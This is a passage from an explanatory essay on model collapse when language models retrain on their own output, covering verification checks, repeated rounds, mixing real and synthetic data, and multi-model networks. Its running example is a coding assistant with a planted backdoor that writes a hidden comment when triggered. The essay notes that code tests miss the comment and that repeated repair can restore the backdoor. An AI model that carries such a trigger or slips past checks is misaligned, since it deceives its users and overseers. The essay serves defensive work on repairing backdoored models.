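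A new model trained on 10 million of these answers, unchecked, was worse than the generator, although the generator had learned from only 200,000 examples. A perfect check nearly doubled accuracy. The new model began to beat the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to a check that passes every correct answer and about 54% of wrong ones. This is lower than the roughly 0.80 that the theory would require for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time. The gap may arise because wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another, whereas wrong answers to a two-label question are all the same.

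Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then used the resulting model (the generator) to summarise the whole collection. Models trained on its unchecked summaries performed worse than the generator when given the same amount of data, and nearly matched it when given more. A model trained only on the generated summaries closest to the human ones outperformed the generator.

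A stronger model did not necessarily select better training data. Selecting summaries with a fine-tuned Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked about as well as choosing at random. But training on the summaries to which Llama 2, the generator, assigned the highest probability produced a model that outperformed it. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the articles, most of which were new to the generator, so the selected article-summary pairs contained information from outside the model.

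The coding company has a better check than most because it can run the code. But "# the heron approves" is a comment, which does not run, so code containing it would still pass every functional test. The company needs a separate check for the line, and neither check would catch a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text.

Checks can also make the data narrower. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests concern an old programming language, and the assistant's code passes the tests 30% of the time for those requests and 90% for the rest. About 9,000 examples would pass, including about 3 in the old language, so that language's share of the data would fall by two thirds. Five attempts at each old-language request would raise the chance of at least one passing answer to about 83%, if the attempts succeed independently.

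### When repeated rounds stop helping

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a linear model that learned from *n* real examples with *d* inputs. The model answers *m* new questions, with random noise of size *s* added to each answer. A checker that knows the truth keeps the answers that fall within a tolerance δ of it, and the model retrains on those. Without the checker, the error after retraining is of the order of

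d/n + d·s²/m

The model already had the first term before retraining, so unchecked self-training only adds to the error. When the noise is larger than the model's typical error and the tolerance is smaller, retraining all the weights on checked answers changes this to

(d/n) · (δ/s)⁴ + d·δ·s/m

Noise helps the model correct its errors. If its answer to a question is too high, the noise spreads its attempts around that value, and the checker keeps those that land closer to the truth. If the noise is tiny, every attempt at such a question is wrong in the same way, so the checker keeps mainly the questions that the model already answered well, and retraining on them improves it little. For a language model, this suggests sampling varied answers before checking them.

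When a repair updates only some of the weights, the error first falls and then rises as the tolerance for accepting examples shrinks, because the frozen weights keep their errors and a very strict check leaves too few examples. Sheen and Zhou saw a similar pattern when they predicted how similar people would judge two sentences to be. They retrained a linear predictor on top of a fixed encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and an intermediate tolerance worked best whether they updated all the predictor's weights or half of them. They note that the human scores they used as the truth are noisy, which may have contributed to this result.

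If the company repeats the process with a strict check, each round leaves at most a fraction 2(δ/s)⁴/9 of the inherited squared error. With a tolerance of half the noise, this fraction would be 1.4%, assuming that ratio is small enough for the theorem to apply. More rounds do not remove the sampling error, which is of order d·δ·s/m. Nearly all the improvement would therefore come in the first round or two. After that, only a larger batch or a better check would help. With a loose check, progress is slow. If the tolerance is ten times the noise, removing a fixed share of the inherited error takes at least on the order of 100 rounds.

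These results require a checker that is always right. A checker with a consistent bias would probably pull the model towards that bias. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues with a slightly inaccurate checker, training on about 10,000 selected examples produced a better classifier than training on more.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, propose training a small network to select data that pull the model back towards the truth. They say this prevents collapse without increasing the sample size from one generation to the next. However, their proof assumes that sampling noise shrinks to zero over time, which requires the sample size to grow, though only slowly, whereas unfiltered training needs faster-than-linear growth. The filter must learn from labelled good and bad examples, so it also depends on outside information.

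### Mixtures and several models

Dohmatob and colleagues found that a fixed share of poor synthetic data leaves a permanent error, which they call strong collapse. This result depends partly on how training combines the real and synthetic data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms that the error persists when training mixes the two throughout, but finds that splitting the training into two stages avoids it. This is probably because a stage with only real data can correct what the model learned from the synthetic data. The finding suggests ending a repair with training on trusted human-written examples, though it covers only linear regression.

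The kind of synthetic data also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that most of the benefit came from rephrased natural text. Newly generated textbook-style data often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural data. This makes sense because a rephrased document keeps the content of a real one.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) estimates that the best share of rephrased text in training data rises with the computing budget, reaching about 32% at 10²² operations. At that scale, a model trained with 32% rephrased text beat one trained with none on most benchmarks, and it could also outperform the model that did the rephrasing.

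*When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) reports that when the number of examples is limited, adding a new real question helps more than adding another answer to an old one. Questions that a model invented from existing ones seemed to help, but only because they added more data. With equal amounts of data, extra answers to the original questions did better. A coding company should therefore collect more real requests before it generates many answers to the same ones.

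In practice, models also train on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which an arrow shows that one model trains on another's output. A source is stable if it never retrains, such as a collection of real data or a frozen model. In this network, a model collapses if it receives data, directly or indirectly, from any learning model that has no path back to a stable source. In one example, a model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does a second model that learns from both the first and a stable source. A third model learns only from another model but is safe because that model's data trace back to stable sources.

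Some good data is not enough if an assistant is also trained on the output of a drifting model. The coding company should find out what its other data suppliers train their models on. It could use a frozen copy of a trusted model as a stable source of data, although that would also preserve the copy's errors.

### What one repair round can do

A single repair differs from a chain of models each trained on the previous one's output. In a repair, the company chooses the requests, so the mix of topics doesn't depend on what the assistant tends to write about. A repair also starts from a trained model and takes relatively few training steps, whereas each generation in the TinyStories experiments started from random weights.

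The averaging example gives a rough idea of how much those small steps matter. Suppose the assistant's original 10,000 examples left a squared error of 1 unit. A batch of 1,000 self-written answers has ten times the sampling error, or 10 units. If the company retrained from scratch on that batch alone, the total would rise from 1 to 11. If the fine-tune moves the model only a tenth of the way towards the batch, the added error shrinks by a factor of 100, from 10 to 0.1, and the total is 1.1.

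This covers only random error. A repair can also shift the assistant in a consistent direction, for instance if the company samples answers at a low temperature. Suppose the assistant uses one coding style 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so the less common style appears in only 16% of the sampled answers. An assistant that fully learned this distribution would use that style about half as often as before. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this effect.

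A repair preserves any mistakes that a check doesn't remove, and it may also weaken rare skills. If the repair set has no examples in the old programming language, training could change the weights the assistant uses for that language without any examples to maintain the skill.

There is little evidence on how large these effects are. In the summarisation test, a single unchecked round with the same amount of data made Llama-2-7B worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a model that generates the shapes of molecules, and most of its decline under replacement came in the first synthetic round. Both experiments suggest that one round isn't always safe. However, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* finds a large gap between theoretical forecasts of harm from a single round and the benefits developers have obtained from rephrased data.

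None of these experiments measured how much variety or rare skill a chat model loses after a short fine-tune on its own answers. The closest figures are Kim and colleagues' measurements of drift after backdoor repair, which come from training on answers the model did not generate. One careful round of training on its own answers is probably safe for most abilities, but the company would have to test this on its own assistant.

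### Repairing the same model again

Suppose the company repairs the assistant, uses it to write new data, finds another trigger, and repairs it again with those data. Random errors accumulate slowly over repeated repairs. In the averaging example, each repair adds 0.1 units of error, so ten repairs raise the error from 1 to 2 units.

Consistent changes build up much faster. If each repair shifts the assistant by the same amount in the same direction, the squared error from the shift is 100 times as large after ten repairs as after one. The temperature example is even worse, because each full cycle squares the odds. The less common coding style would fall from 30% to 16% after one cycle, 3% after two and 0.1% after three.

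Repeated repair can also bring the backdoor back, a risk that collapse theory doesn't cover. If the first repair only suppressed the backdoor, the assistant might still write the heron comment when it sees an untested version of the trigger. If such answers enter the second repair set unchecked, training on them would restore the behaviour.

The company can avoid most of this by starting each repair from the original assistant rather than from the last repaired version. It can save the original assistant, the clean examples and every set of corrective examples. When it finds a second trigger, it can train the saved assistant once on both corrective sets, using answers it has already checked. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the saved assistant is a stable source, and every repair is one step away from it. This takes more computing than a small additional fine-tune because each repair repeats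 the earlier ones, but the difference is small for a few thousand examples.

### What to measure before and after

The company should set aside human-written requests and answers before the first repair and never train on them. Measuring the loss on these examples separately for each programming language or type of task would show whether a rare skill is getting worse while the average stays the same. The company would have to write extra tests for skills that appear in only a few examples.

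One way to measure variety is to collect perhaps 50 answers to each of several hundred requests before and after retraining, with the same sampling settings, and compare the length of the answers, the share of word sequences that are unique, and how often different requests produce the same opening. A person should also read some of the answers, since Liu and Han found that nonsense can score well on such measures.

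For code, it also helps to record how often the first answer passes the tests and how often at least one of the 50 does. If the first rate rises while the second falls, the assistant has become more consistent but no longer finds some solutions it used to find, so a check would have fewer good answers to select in any later round.

To help explain any change, the company could fine-tune another copy of the assistant as a control, using human-written answers to the same requests for the same number of steps. If both copies lose the same skill, the cause is probably the fine-tuning itself. If only the self-trained copy loses it, the cause is more likely the model-generated answers.

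Every later version should be given the same tests as the original assistant and also compared with the version before it. A 2% loss per repair could easily be mistaken for noise, but over ten repairs it would compound to about 18%.
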